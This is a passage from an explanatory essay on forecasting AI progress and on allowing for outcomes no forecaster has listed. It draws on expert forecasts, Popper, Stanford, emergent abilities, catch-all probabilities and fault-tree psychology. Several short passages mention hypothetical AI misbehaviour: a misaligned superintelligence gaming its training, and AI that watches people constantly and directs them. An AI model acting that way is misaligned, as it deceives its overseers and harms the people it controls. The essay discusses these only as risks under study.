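| Source | Published forecast | Approximate chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
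| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 20% by 2039, after removing the condition | 15% |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Even odds by about mid-2034 | 60% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 | 85% |

The last column is partly guesswork, especially the 85%, which lies nine years beyond the published figure. Greenblatt's date is also for a harder milestone, AI that beats the top human experts at remote work, so 60% may be slightly low. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much, and anyone who expects such a slowdown would need to reduce its figure first.

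Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project rely on much of the same evidence from METR, so they share half the weight, a quarter each, and the panel gets the other half. The weighted average is 0.5 × 15% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.25 × 85%, or about 44%. The median of the three forecasts would be Greenblatt's 60% and would ignore how far away the other two are, though medians work well within a large panel.

If a measured trend covers the event, the forecaster should add it as another source, since neither the individuals in the tournament nor their median forecast beat trend extrapolation. The example doesn't include a trend because no measured trend covers every office occupation.

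The result then needs widening, because the weights are themselves uncertain. The tournament's AI questions favoured one group over the other by a factor of about three, and none of the later records is long enough to justify a larger factor. The forecaster can therefore recalculate with three times as much weight on one side as on the other:

- With three quarters of the weight on the panel, the chance is 29%.
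- With three quarters on Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project, it is 58%.

A fair summary is about 45%, with a range from 30% to 60%. For a quantity such as a time horizon, the forecaster would combine the logarithms of the forecasts and then widen the range by a factor of two or more, as with Cotra's forecast.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030 and could justify a larger factor. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he has, the specialists will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the weights will hardly change.

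## Why some outcomes cannot be listed in advance

Combining forecasts helps predict an outcome only if at least one forecaster has thought of it. "We do not know what we do not know" means that some outcomes are on nobody's list. Several leading AI researchers have made similar remarks since late 2025, though most were making a weaker claim.

### What the experts meant

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compares forecasting AI to driving in fog. Fore (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right*, quotes him telling Senator Bernie Sanders that people can see a year or two ahead, but "10 years out, we have no idea what's going to happen". In a later interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*, he argued that nobody ten years ago would have predicted today's AI. His claim is about how far ahead people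 can see, and it doesn't separate outcomes that forecasters fail to imagine from outcomes they imagine but date wrongly. In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. He foresaw AI that reads scans, but expected it to replace radiologists far too soon.

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) comes closest to claiming literally that some outcomes cannot be listed in advance. He calls its last section "a catchall for unknown unknowns" and accepts that no list of them could be complete. His examples include an AI that founds a religion with millions of converts, and one that watches people constantly and tells them what to do at every moment. These are no longer unknown unknowns, since he can describe them, and he adds that he could think of dozens more with the creator of the television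 series *Black Mirror*. Many outcomes may therefore be missing from forecasts only because nobody has spent a little time looking for them.

*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) is mainly about known unknowns, questions whose possible answers Irving can state but has no way to settle in time. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He expects the basic disagreements about AI safety to last until it is too late to change course. He is vaguer about how a disaster would happen. When an interviewer from 80,000 Hours asked whether a misaligned superintelligence would be gaming its training or playing an evil character, he said he couldn't distinguish the possibilities precisely enough.

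The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, likens training an AI to raising a tiger cub that may grow up dangerous or friendly. This is also a known unknown, because both outcomes can be named in advance but their odds are unknown.

### Popper's argument from future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper offered a general reason why forecasts of history must fail. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out its steps, of which these are the core:

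- The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on history.
- No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
- Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Anyone who predicted a discovery in full would have to state it, and so would already have made it. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age forecaster who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, the forecaster has to describe a wheel, and so invents it. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he couldn't know what people would later learn about growing food.

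Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the middle step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that nobody knows yet, then nobody knows them now, but it doesn't follow that any exist. This is a good objection to Popper's claim to have a logical proof, but it makes little difference to a forecaster, because history gives ample evidence that people keep discovering things no one anticipated. The article accepts this.

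More importantly, the argument rules out only a full description of a discovery in advance. Around 1900, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. Popper also allowed that economists can predict what will happen under specified conditions. A forecaster can therefore list "someone finds a cheap way to store electricity" without knowing the chemistry.

Some outcomes can't be described even roughly without a concept that people lack. In March 2025 the genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, and millions of customers had to worry about who would buy their DNA data. Nobody in 1926 could have listed that worry, because nobody knew that DNA carried inheritance.

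Over a single decade, such gaps are usually small. But Amodei expects AI to compress a century of scientific progress into ten years, and if he is right, a list of outcomes for 2036 made today will be about as incomplete as a list for 2026 made in 1926. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei and others, takes a similar view in a speech to a meeting of the International Monetary Fund, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He quoted the writer Vernor Vinge's description of "a point where our models must be discarded". Both men help run a company that sells AI, so forecasters should discount their view of its pace. Popper's argument implies that the number of missing outcomes rises with the speed of discovery, though it gives no figure for that number.

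### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford points out that this works only if the right theory is among the ones they considered. He argues from the history of science that it often wasn't, even when the evidence of the day supported it as well as the theory they accepted.

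Stanford's main cases are nineteenth-century theories of inheritance. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs, which pass them to the child. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both had grown from the same inherited material. August Weismann later came closer to the modern view, but assumed that the hereditary material is divided up as the body grows, so that each cell keeps only the part it needs. In fact, almost every cell keeps a full copy. Darwin and Weismann were among the best biologists of their time, yet they missed possibilities that are now taught in schools.

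One reply is that far more scientists are searching for alternatives today, with better instruments. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may make modern scientists more cautious about unusual ideas. Neither side has measured how often specialists miss the right theory today. Stanford's cases also come from fields where a revolution did happen, so they can't show how often specialists had thought of everything important.

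Stanford's argument is also about theories, not the events on a forecaster's list, so it applies most directly to the models behind a forecast. Epoch AI drew its separate line for reasoning models only after such models existed, and the AI Futures Project's full model had nearly ruled out the speed-up that METR later reported. A forecaster who chooses the best of four growth curves is in Darwin's position if the right one is a fifth that nobody has drawn. This is a good reason not to divide all the probability among the existing curves, but we can't tell from Stanford's history how much to reserve for others.

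### Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

AI has its own version of the problem. Companies train language models by having them predict the next piece of a text, and measure their average error, known as the loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls along a smooth curve:

L(C) ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

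Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that particular abilities don't follow such smooth curves. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. On MMLU, the test of exam questions, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, little better than guessing, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day because any one day can vary far more than the average.

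Researchers soon called such abilities "emergent", but others doubted that the jumps were real. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of the jumps. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit sum right with probability p, it gets the whole sum right with probability p³. By that formula, GPT-3's scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of less than 22%, then 43%, then 93%. This improvement looks much more gradual, but few people would have confidently predicted the 93% from the first two figures.

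Researchers still disagree about how far scoring methods explain sudden jumps in AI performance, but less than they did. Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their loss, a measure of prediction error, falls below a certain threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring may therefore explain some jumps, and loss thresholds may explain others. OpenAI used much smaller models to accurately predict GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems. But on a test of whether models judge past decisions fairly, GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed a trend of larger models doing worse.

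This dispute is mostly about dates. People already expected that computers might do addition, and were surprised only by the size of model at which it appeared. Ganguli and colleagues also observe that some of a model's abilities go undiscovered until a user happens to try the right input, which matters more for outcomes nobody has listed. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players found that they could get it to discuss any subject. A company can test only for abilities it has thought of, so a released model may have others that nobody has listed. These findings are strong evidence that such abilities exist, but not that they usually matter.

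### Reactions and secrets

People also change the future by reacting to what they expect. Karl Marx predicted that capitalism would collapse from its internal faults. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx and correct those faults, so his prediction helped to prevent the collapse. The forecasts of automated AI research by 2027 could prove wrong in the same way, if governments or companies respond to them by slowing development.

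The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it, if the forecaster knows how they will respond. Suppose an analyst announces that x% of a city's programmers will lose their jobs, and the warning leads some of them to retrain, so that (30 − x/2)% lose their jobs. A forecast of 30% would be wrong, because only 15% would lose their jobs, but a forecast of 20% would be right.

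The method requires the forecaster to know the possible reactions, so it fails when people respond in a new way. Clark's speech gives an example of how quickly responses can build on one another. As AI improved at coding, it also got better at finding weaknesses in software, and both defenders and criminals rushed to use it. A forecaster can list the first reactions fairly easily, but the list grows much longer with each further round. This argument is therefore strong for forecasts of society over ten years and weak for forecasts of a benchmark score next spring.

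Secrecy is the easiest of these causes to remedy, because somebody already knows the missing fact. *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) warns about AI systems that companies develop and use in private. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and removed much of the evidence from METR's report on its research.

A more striking case came on 5 December 2026, when the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. People at both companies already knew about the weaknesses in November, when a well-informed outsider could only have guessed at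 them.

Company secrecy makes outsiders' lists of possible outcomes shorter than they could be, but it doesn't show that any outcome is missing from every list. Rules requiring companies to disclose more would narrow the gap between outsiders and insiders. Insiders still face the limits that Popper and Stanford described.

### Ten surprises from 2020 to 2026

Past surprises give a rough idea of how often nobody had described an outcome in advance. The table counts an outcome as described if someone had published the idea clearly enough for a reader to prepare for it.

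| Surprise | What people had expected or written | Bin |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a model to think step by step makes it much better at arithmetic (2022) | Apparently nothing | Never described |
| A model acquires another model's liking for owls from lists of numbers (2025) | Apparently nothing | Never described |
| Models improve sharply by using more compute on each question (2024) | A researcher had measured the effect in a board game | Described but ignored |
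| Many people form close attachments to chatbots (2023 onwards) | A computer scientist had warned of it in 1976 | Described but ignored |
| ChatGPT gains a million users in five days (2022) | The highest guess inside OpenAI was reportedly 100,000 in a week | Given a low probability |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (2025) | Superforecasters and specialists both gave it less than a 10% chance | Given a low probability |
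| The matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 (2026) | Many researchers expected 2 | Given a low probability |
| AI threatens illustrators' work before most taxi drivers' (2022) | Economists had thought taxi drivers far more exposed | Expected at another time |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem (2026) | AI researchers' median date was about 2054 | Expected at another time |
| AI finds weaknesses in widely used cryptography (2026) | Governments were preparing for quantum computers to break it later | Expected at another time |

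Only two of the ten seem to have been truly unimagined. Kojima and colleagues (2022) added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and a model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Cloud and colleagues (2025) set up a model to favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they trained a copy of the original model on those lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from about 12%, though the lists never mentioned animals. Both findings fit Popper's argument well, because they are facts about how language models work, which people could hardly have described before such models existed.

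The two ignored warnings were easy to find. Andy Jones, who later co-authored the paper by Ganguli and colleagues, showed in 2021 that a program playing the board game Hex could make up for less training by computing for longer on each move. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote a chatbot in the 1960s, was alarmed by how readily people confided in it and said so in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Forecasters who missed these outcomes needed to read more widely, and a better theory of unknown unknowns wouldn't have helped them.

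Whether a forecaster can list an outcome in advance depends heavily on how they divide up the possibilities, as matrix multiplication shows. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the power of n that governs how many operations it takes to multiply two large n-by-n matrices. Mathematicians knew that it was at least 2 and at most about 2.37. As Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI's AI-generated proof of November 2026 established that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows therefore takes roughly ten times as many operations as it would if the exponent were 2. A list with the entries "exactly 2" and "more than 2" would have included the result, but a list of particular values might well have left out 9/4, and nobody had listed the method of proof.

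The cryptographic weaknesses could also belong in more than one category. Mathematicians had known since Peter Shor's work in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break some common encryption, and in 2022 the US government set 2035 as its target for reducing that danger. People had therefore foreseen that they would have to replace much of the internet's cryptography, but for a different reason and at a later date. Until the companies publish their methods, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had thought of the mathematics before.

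The count of two in ten is too low for most individual forecasters, because it applies to someone who knew everything that had been published, including a paper about Hex and a book from 1976. Early descriptions of an event are also easier to find once it has happened, and people may not yet have noticed the most important unimagined development of these years. The count is not a probability for the next decade, because the ten cases are memorable ones, not a random sample.

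Still, eight of the ten called for ordinary improvements, such as wider ranges, earlier dates and more reading outside one's own field. The other two show why those improvements aren't enough. Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting trick, and within about two years companies were training models to reason that way, just as progress sped up. Anyone in 2020 could have listed faster progress from an unknown cause as a possible outcome, even though nobody could have listed this particular trick.

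An entry like that can also help people prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to the December 2026 discovery by moving up their switch to the new US encryption standards to the first half of 2027. They could do this because cryptographers had already designed those standards to resist quantum computers, and the weaknesses AI found do not affect the standards.

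## Leaving probability for outcomes not on the list

A forecaster who divides 100% of the probability among the outcomes they have thought of gives every other outcome a probability of zero, often without meaning to. The usual remedy is to add a catch-all entry for "something else", though it is hard to decide how much probability to leave for it.

Some forecasts don't need a catch-all for unlisted outcomes. AI either will or won't outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by the end of 2036, so "yes" and "no" cover every case. But someone can always add to a list of causes, scenarios or models. The weights given earlier to the four growth curves, 13%, 28%, 28% and 31%, add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for a fifth curve. A catch-all of 10% would reduce those weights to about 12%, 25%, 25% and 28%.

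### What "something else" predicts

Forecasters normally revise probabilities with Bayes' rule. They multiply each hypothesis's starting probability by its likelihood, meaning the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Each of the four curves gave a time horizon for September 2026 that a forecaster could compare with the measured 40 hours, but "some other curve" gave no specific prediction.

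Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, set out the difficulty formally. In simplified notation, the probability of the evidence E is:

P(E) = P(H₁) · P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) · P(E | Hₙ) + τ · x

A forecaster can give some starting probability to a catch-all, the hypothesis that every listed hypothesis is false. Nobody knows how likely the evidence would be if the catch-all were true, because it doesn't specify what would happen instead. This unknown likelihood affects every revised probability, because Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the evidence, which includes the catch-all's share. The likelihood cancels out only when the forecaster compares two listed hypotheses with each other.

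In their example, a food inspector believes that each dish has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella if the kitchen follows the rules and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She tests five dishes and all five are positive. The chance of that is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for a careless one. If she started with even odds, she should now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless. Then she realizes that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she gives this explanation the same starting probability as the other two, it is now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

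Suppose she had set aside 5% for "something else" before testing. If the unlisted explanation made five positives certain, that 5% should rise to 99.7%. If it gave them a one in 10,000 chance, the 5% should fall to about 3%. She can't tell which figure is right until she thinks of the strips.

The unknown likelihood matters less when a listed hypothesis has predicted the evidence well. If the forecaster had given a fifth growth curve 10% at the start, even a perfect prediction of September's horizon would have raised it to only 13%, because the other curves also came fairly close. A forecaster can therefore treat evidence that was improbable on every listed hypothesis as a rough sign that the catch-all's probability might need to rise a great deal.

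In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested including a catch-all for unlisted hypotheses but giving it no probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn develop this into open-minded Bayesianism. Most of the time, a person using this method considers only the listed hypotheses and treats every probability as conditional on one of them being true. When a new hypothesis turns up, they take it out of the catch-all, give it a starting probability in retrospect and work out how well it would have predicted the evidence they already have. This allows old evidence to support a new hypothesis. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't do that, because a hypothesis nobody had considered has no probability to raise.

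The drawback, which Wenmackers and Romeijn accept, is that all the results are conditional. A forecaster could say that the exponential with a 131-day doubling time is about twice as probable as the one with a 196-day doubling time, but not how probable either is. That may be enough for a scientist comparing theories, but someone deciding whether to build a power station needs an overall probability, and so has to assign some probability to the catch-all.

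Given enough data, a standard Bayesian's predictions come to agree with those of the true hypothesis, provided that hypothesis was on the list from the start. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, and offers a modified version that preserves a form of it.

### Adding a new outcome to an old list

In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Karni and Vierø propose a rule for revising probabilities when someone discovers a new possible outcome. The rule moves the same fraction of each old outcome's probability to the new one, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. This reverses ordinary updating, which eliminates outcomes and scales up the probabilities of the rest. One of their examples is Columbus, who could have listed sinking, turning back or reaching India as possible results of his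 voyage, but could not have listed finding a continent unknown to Europeans.

Suppose a forecaster assumes that AI progress will slow before 2031 and asks what the main cause will be. The forecaster starts with a list of three causes, then thinks of a fourth, an agreement between governments to limit AI, and judges it 20% likely.

| Main cause of the slowdown | Old list | With the new cause | Old list with a catch-all | With the new cause and a catch-all |
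|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of chips | 50% | 40% | 45% | 35% |
| Shortage of electricity | 30% | 24% | 27% | 21% |
| Falling investment | 20% | 16% | 18% | 14% |
| Government limits | not listed | 20% | not listed | 20% |
| Something else | not listed | not listed | 10% | 10% |

The first three causes stay in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2 throughout. If government limits had warranted only 4%, the forecaster could have taken all of it from the catch-all and left the other causes unchanged, but the catch-all would then have shrunk to 6%. The philosopher John Earman worried that if every new theory gets its probability from the same reserve, later theories will get ever smaller shares. Forecasters can avoid this by topping up the catch-all, as in the last column. Having just found an important cause that they had missed, they have little reason to think the list is now complete.

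Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that keeping the ratios is sometimes a mistake. Suppose your partner says she will be working late, but that evening you see her enter your best friend's house. You put the probability of an affair at 80% and of an ordinary warm friendship at 20%. Another friend then suggests a possibility you hadn't thought of, that the two of them might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This makes friendship a much better explanation of the visit. An affair might now seem less likely than friendship, but the rule would keep it four times as likely.

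A defender of the rule could say that thinking of the party doesn't change the ratios, and that a second, separate step of learning does. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, because there is no new evidence to justify it. They accept the rule when the new possibility doesn't affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In the forecaster's list it might well affect this, because the threat of government limits could scare off investors, making falling investment more likely relative to a shortage of electricity.

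*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) gives two cases that make it doubtful that any formal rule could work. In one, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and give Bob and the landlord a 50% chance each of being the singer. Then you realise there might be a second tenant. Bob and the landlord should stay equally likely, perhaps at 40% each, which leaves 20% for the second tenant. The chance that the singer is a tenant therefore rises from 50% to 60%.

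In the other case, somebody is about to toss a fair British ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and the lion 50% each. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 50%, and the probability for Stonehenge should come only from the lion's 50%. The two cases have the same structure, with two equal possibilities and a new one in the same category as one of them, but they need opposite treatment.

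You got the original odds in one case by counting the people in the flat, and in the other by knowing that the coin was fair. A forecaster who thinks of a blockade of Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, faces the same choice. If the forecaster reached 50% for a chip shortage by judging chip supply as a whole, the blockade's probability should come out of that 50%, as with Stonehenge. If the forecaster reached 50% by adding up shortages of memory and packaging, the blockade should raise the total, as with the second tenant.

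Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to Mahtani that people first need to work out how the new possibility fits among the old ones, and only then decide its probability. This order is good practice whichever rule one prefers. Some discoveries also remove old possibilities from the list, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend reverse Bayesianism to allow for this.

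Steele and Stefánsson doubt whether a catch-all even makes sense. Defining "everything else" seems to require a grasp of all the possibilities, which is what a person using a catch-all lacks. This is a serious problem for a scientist whose catch-all covers every theory anyone might ever propose, but a smaller one for a forecaster, who only has to be able to recognise afterwards that none of the listed outcomes happened.

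### Counting types that have appeared once

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked on the problem of unseen types while breaking German codes during the Second World War, and Good published a solution in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is:

P(new type) ≈ n₁ / N

N is the number of observations so far, and n₁ is the number whose type has appeared exactly once. To see why this works, we can remove each observation from the record in turn and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. It would have been new only if no other observation had the same type.

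A company might have recorded 40 interruptions at its data centres: 14 power cuts, 11 cooling failures, 8 network faults, 4 software errors, a flood, a theft and a strike. Three of these types have appeared only once, so the chance that the next interruption will be of a new type is about 3/40, or 7.5%. Over the next ten interruptions, the chance of at least one new type is about 50%, so a list that probably covers the next event may well not cover everything that happens over the next ten years.

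The estimate is imprecise when n₁ is small. If only one event had been the sole example of its type, instead of three, the estimate would have been 2.5%, and with five it would have been 12.5%. It also depends on how people sort the events. The ten AI surprises of 2020 to 2026 fell into four types with at least two in each, which gives an estimate of 0%. Counting each surprise as its own type would give 100%. The method works much better for records with natural categories, such as species or mechanical faults, than for history.

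The estimate also assumes that future events will come from the same source as past ones. A data centre in 2030 may run AI agents that cause kinds of failure no current equipment can produce. When technology is changing quickly, it is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Correcting for a mistaken model

A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, correct for this with a standard formula:

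P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a model puts a risk at 1%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument behind the estimate is unsound, in which case the risk would be 20%. The corrected risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. More than two thirds of that comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

Allowing for a flawed argument matters most when the estimated probability is tiny. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is, the true risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people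 feared might destroy the Earth. It suggests a chance of one in 10 or one in 100 that the safety assessment contained an error, and argues that this possibility accounts for most of the upper limit on the risk.

To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues look separately at the theory, the model built from it and the arithmetic. If the theory has a 97% chance of being sound, the model 95% and the arithmetic 98%, the whole argument has about a 90% chance of being sound, which leaves the 10% doubt in the example. For error rates, they cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is a lower limit on the share of flawed papers, since many are never retracted. Audits have found errors in about 88% of working spreadsheets, though most of these errors need not change the conclusion.

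The AI Futures Project's full model gave a less than 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's figures later implied. If the group had allowed a 20% chance that the model was wrong, and a 30% chance of such a speed-up in that case, it would have forecast about 9%. The same formula can set the probability for outcomes not on a list. If there is a 10% chance that the list rests on a mistaken picture of AI progress, and a 50% chance that the outcome then falls outside the list, that probability should be 5%.

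When an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues give this reply to the objection that an error could just as well make the true probability lower. The same correction lowers near-certain forecasts. If a model gives 99%, but there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, in which case the true figure is 60%, the corrected probability is about 95%.

The weak point is the probability that applies if the model is wrong. In the first example, the answer is 2.9% if that probability is 20%, but 1.4% if it is 5% and 5.9% if it is 50%. The forecaster has to guess it, for much the same reason that nobody could say what "something else" predicted. A second, independent argument would help more than a better guess. If two independent arguments each had a 10% chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only 1% of the time. But AI forecasts are seldom independent, and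 several of the AI Futures Project's six methods share sources.

### Using the forecaster's own record

Forecasters can also look back at their old lists and count how often what happened was missing from them. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin that similarly bases the catch-all probability on a person's past experience of overlooking things.

Suppose a forecaster has published 25 lists of possible outcomes for the year ahead, and two of them didn't include the actual outcome. The raw miss rate is 8%. With so few cases, it is safer to add one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, a correction that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. This gives 3 out of 27, or 11%. The correction also keeps the estimate above zero for a forecaster whose lists have always included the actual outcome. After 25 such lists,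 the estimate would be 1 out of 27, or about 4%.

A one-year record needs adjusting for a longer forecast. If each year brought an independent 8% chance of an important unlisted development, the chance of at least one would be 34% over five years and 57% over ten. Those figures are too high for a forecast that covers only the state of the world in the final year, because some surprises have no lasting effect. Even so, the catch-all probability on a list for 2036 should probably be several times larger than the one on a list for 2027.

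Such records tend to understate the problem. Forecasters choose questions whose answers they can specify, and those questions are less likely than most to have unexpected answers. Forecasters can also persuade themselves afterwards that an unlisted outcome was on the list. Someone who had listed "regulation" as a cause of slower AI progress might count a trade embargo, a court ruling or a strike by data-centre workers as regulation. Forecasters can guard against this by having another person decide, from the original wording, whether the list included what happened.

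Most forecasters have no such record, so they will have to start with the other two methods. These depend on different guesses and can give very different answers. If one gives 4% and the other 25%, the forecaster can look for the guess that causes the gap, such as how they sorted past events or how badly they think the model might fail.

### Why people leave too little

When people estimate the probability of unlisted outcomes by intuition, they usually set it too low. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among the branches.

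People who saw the full diagram put 7.8% under "all other problems" and 39% under three branches: the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Another group saw the diagram without those three branches. They should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14%. They assigned about a sixth of the missing probability to that category and spread the rest among the causes still shown.

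Experienced car mechanics did better, but raised the catch-all by only about half as much as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate but still didn't adjust enough. Expertise therefore only partly corrects the error, even in a trade where specialists see the same few faults every week. AI forecasters have had far less practice with the outcomes they need to list.

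Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure what "all other" covers, or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. The third would be a particular danger with a well-known scenario such as *AI 2027*, whose detail may lead readers to assume that its writers considered every alternative.

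Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when they split it into two branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general theory around effects like this. They propose that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that each description has a certain amount of support, s:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Naming the parts of an event usually leads people to judge it more probable. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people estimated that natural causes account for 58% of deaths. When others estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. People might have taken the mention of a cause as a hint that it was common, so Tversky and Koehler also asked students to estimate the percentage of couples with as many children as the last digit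 of the student's own telephone number. A random digit gives no such hint, but the estimates for all the digits still added up to more than 100%.

Suppose three named scenarios each have 10 units of support and "something else" has 5. "Something else" then gets a probability of 5/35, or 14%. If somebody spells out what it might include, its support rises to 15 and its probability to 15/45, or 33%, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

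The effect isn't universal. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's probabilities for two opposite possibilities sometimes added up to more than 100% and sometimes to less, whereas support theory implies exactly 100%. Listing examples of what the catch-all covers can also raise its probability too far, since a long enough list would make almost anything seem likely. A forecaster can judge the catch-all once as a single phrase and once with half a dozen examples, and treat the two answers as a range. The named outcomes are worth checking in the same way, because a list with six kinds of AI disaster and one entry for ordinary progress will probably make disaster seem too likely.

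### What different catch-alls cost

Forecasters can use a logarithmic score to compare catch-alls of different sizes. The penalty on each question is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is one point if that probability was 50%, two points if it was 25%, and one more point for each further halving.

Three hypothetical forecasters answer 20 questions and agree about the relative chances of all the listed outcomes. They differ only in the probability they give the catch-all for unlisted outcomes, which is 0%, 5% or 30%. When a listed outcome happens, the 5% forecaster's penalty is 0.07 points higher than the 0% forecaster's, and the 30% forecaster's is 0.51 points higher. When an unlisted outcome happens, the penalty is 1.7 points for the 30% forecaster, 4.3 points for the 5% forecaster and infinite for the 0% forecaster. The table adds up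 these penalties over the 20 questions.

| Unlisted outcomes among 20 questions | Catch-all of 0% | Catch-all of 5% | Catch-all of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| One | Infinite | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| Four | Infinite | 18.5 | 15.2 |

A 5% catch-all lowers the total score by only a point and a half if nothing unexpected happens in 20 questions, and prevents an infinite loss if something does. A 30% catch-all lowers the score much more when surprises are rare, and beats 5% only when about 15% or more of outcomes are unlisted.

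Some scorers avoid an infinite penalty, which may seem excessive for one oversight, by treating every probability below 1% as 1%. This would limit the penalty for a surprise to 6.6 points. The forecaster with no catch-all would then still do slightly worse than the one with 5% if there were one surprise, and better if there were none. How badly a forecast of zero scores depends on the scoring rule, but no sensible rule rewards it once surprises are at all common.

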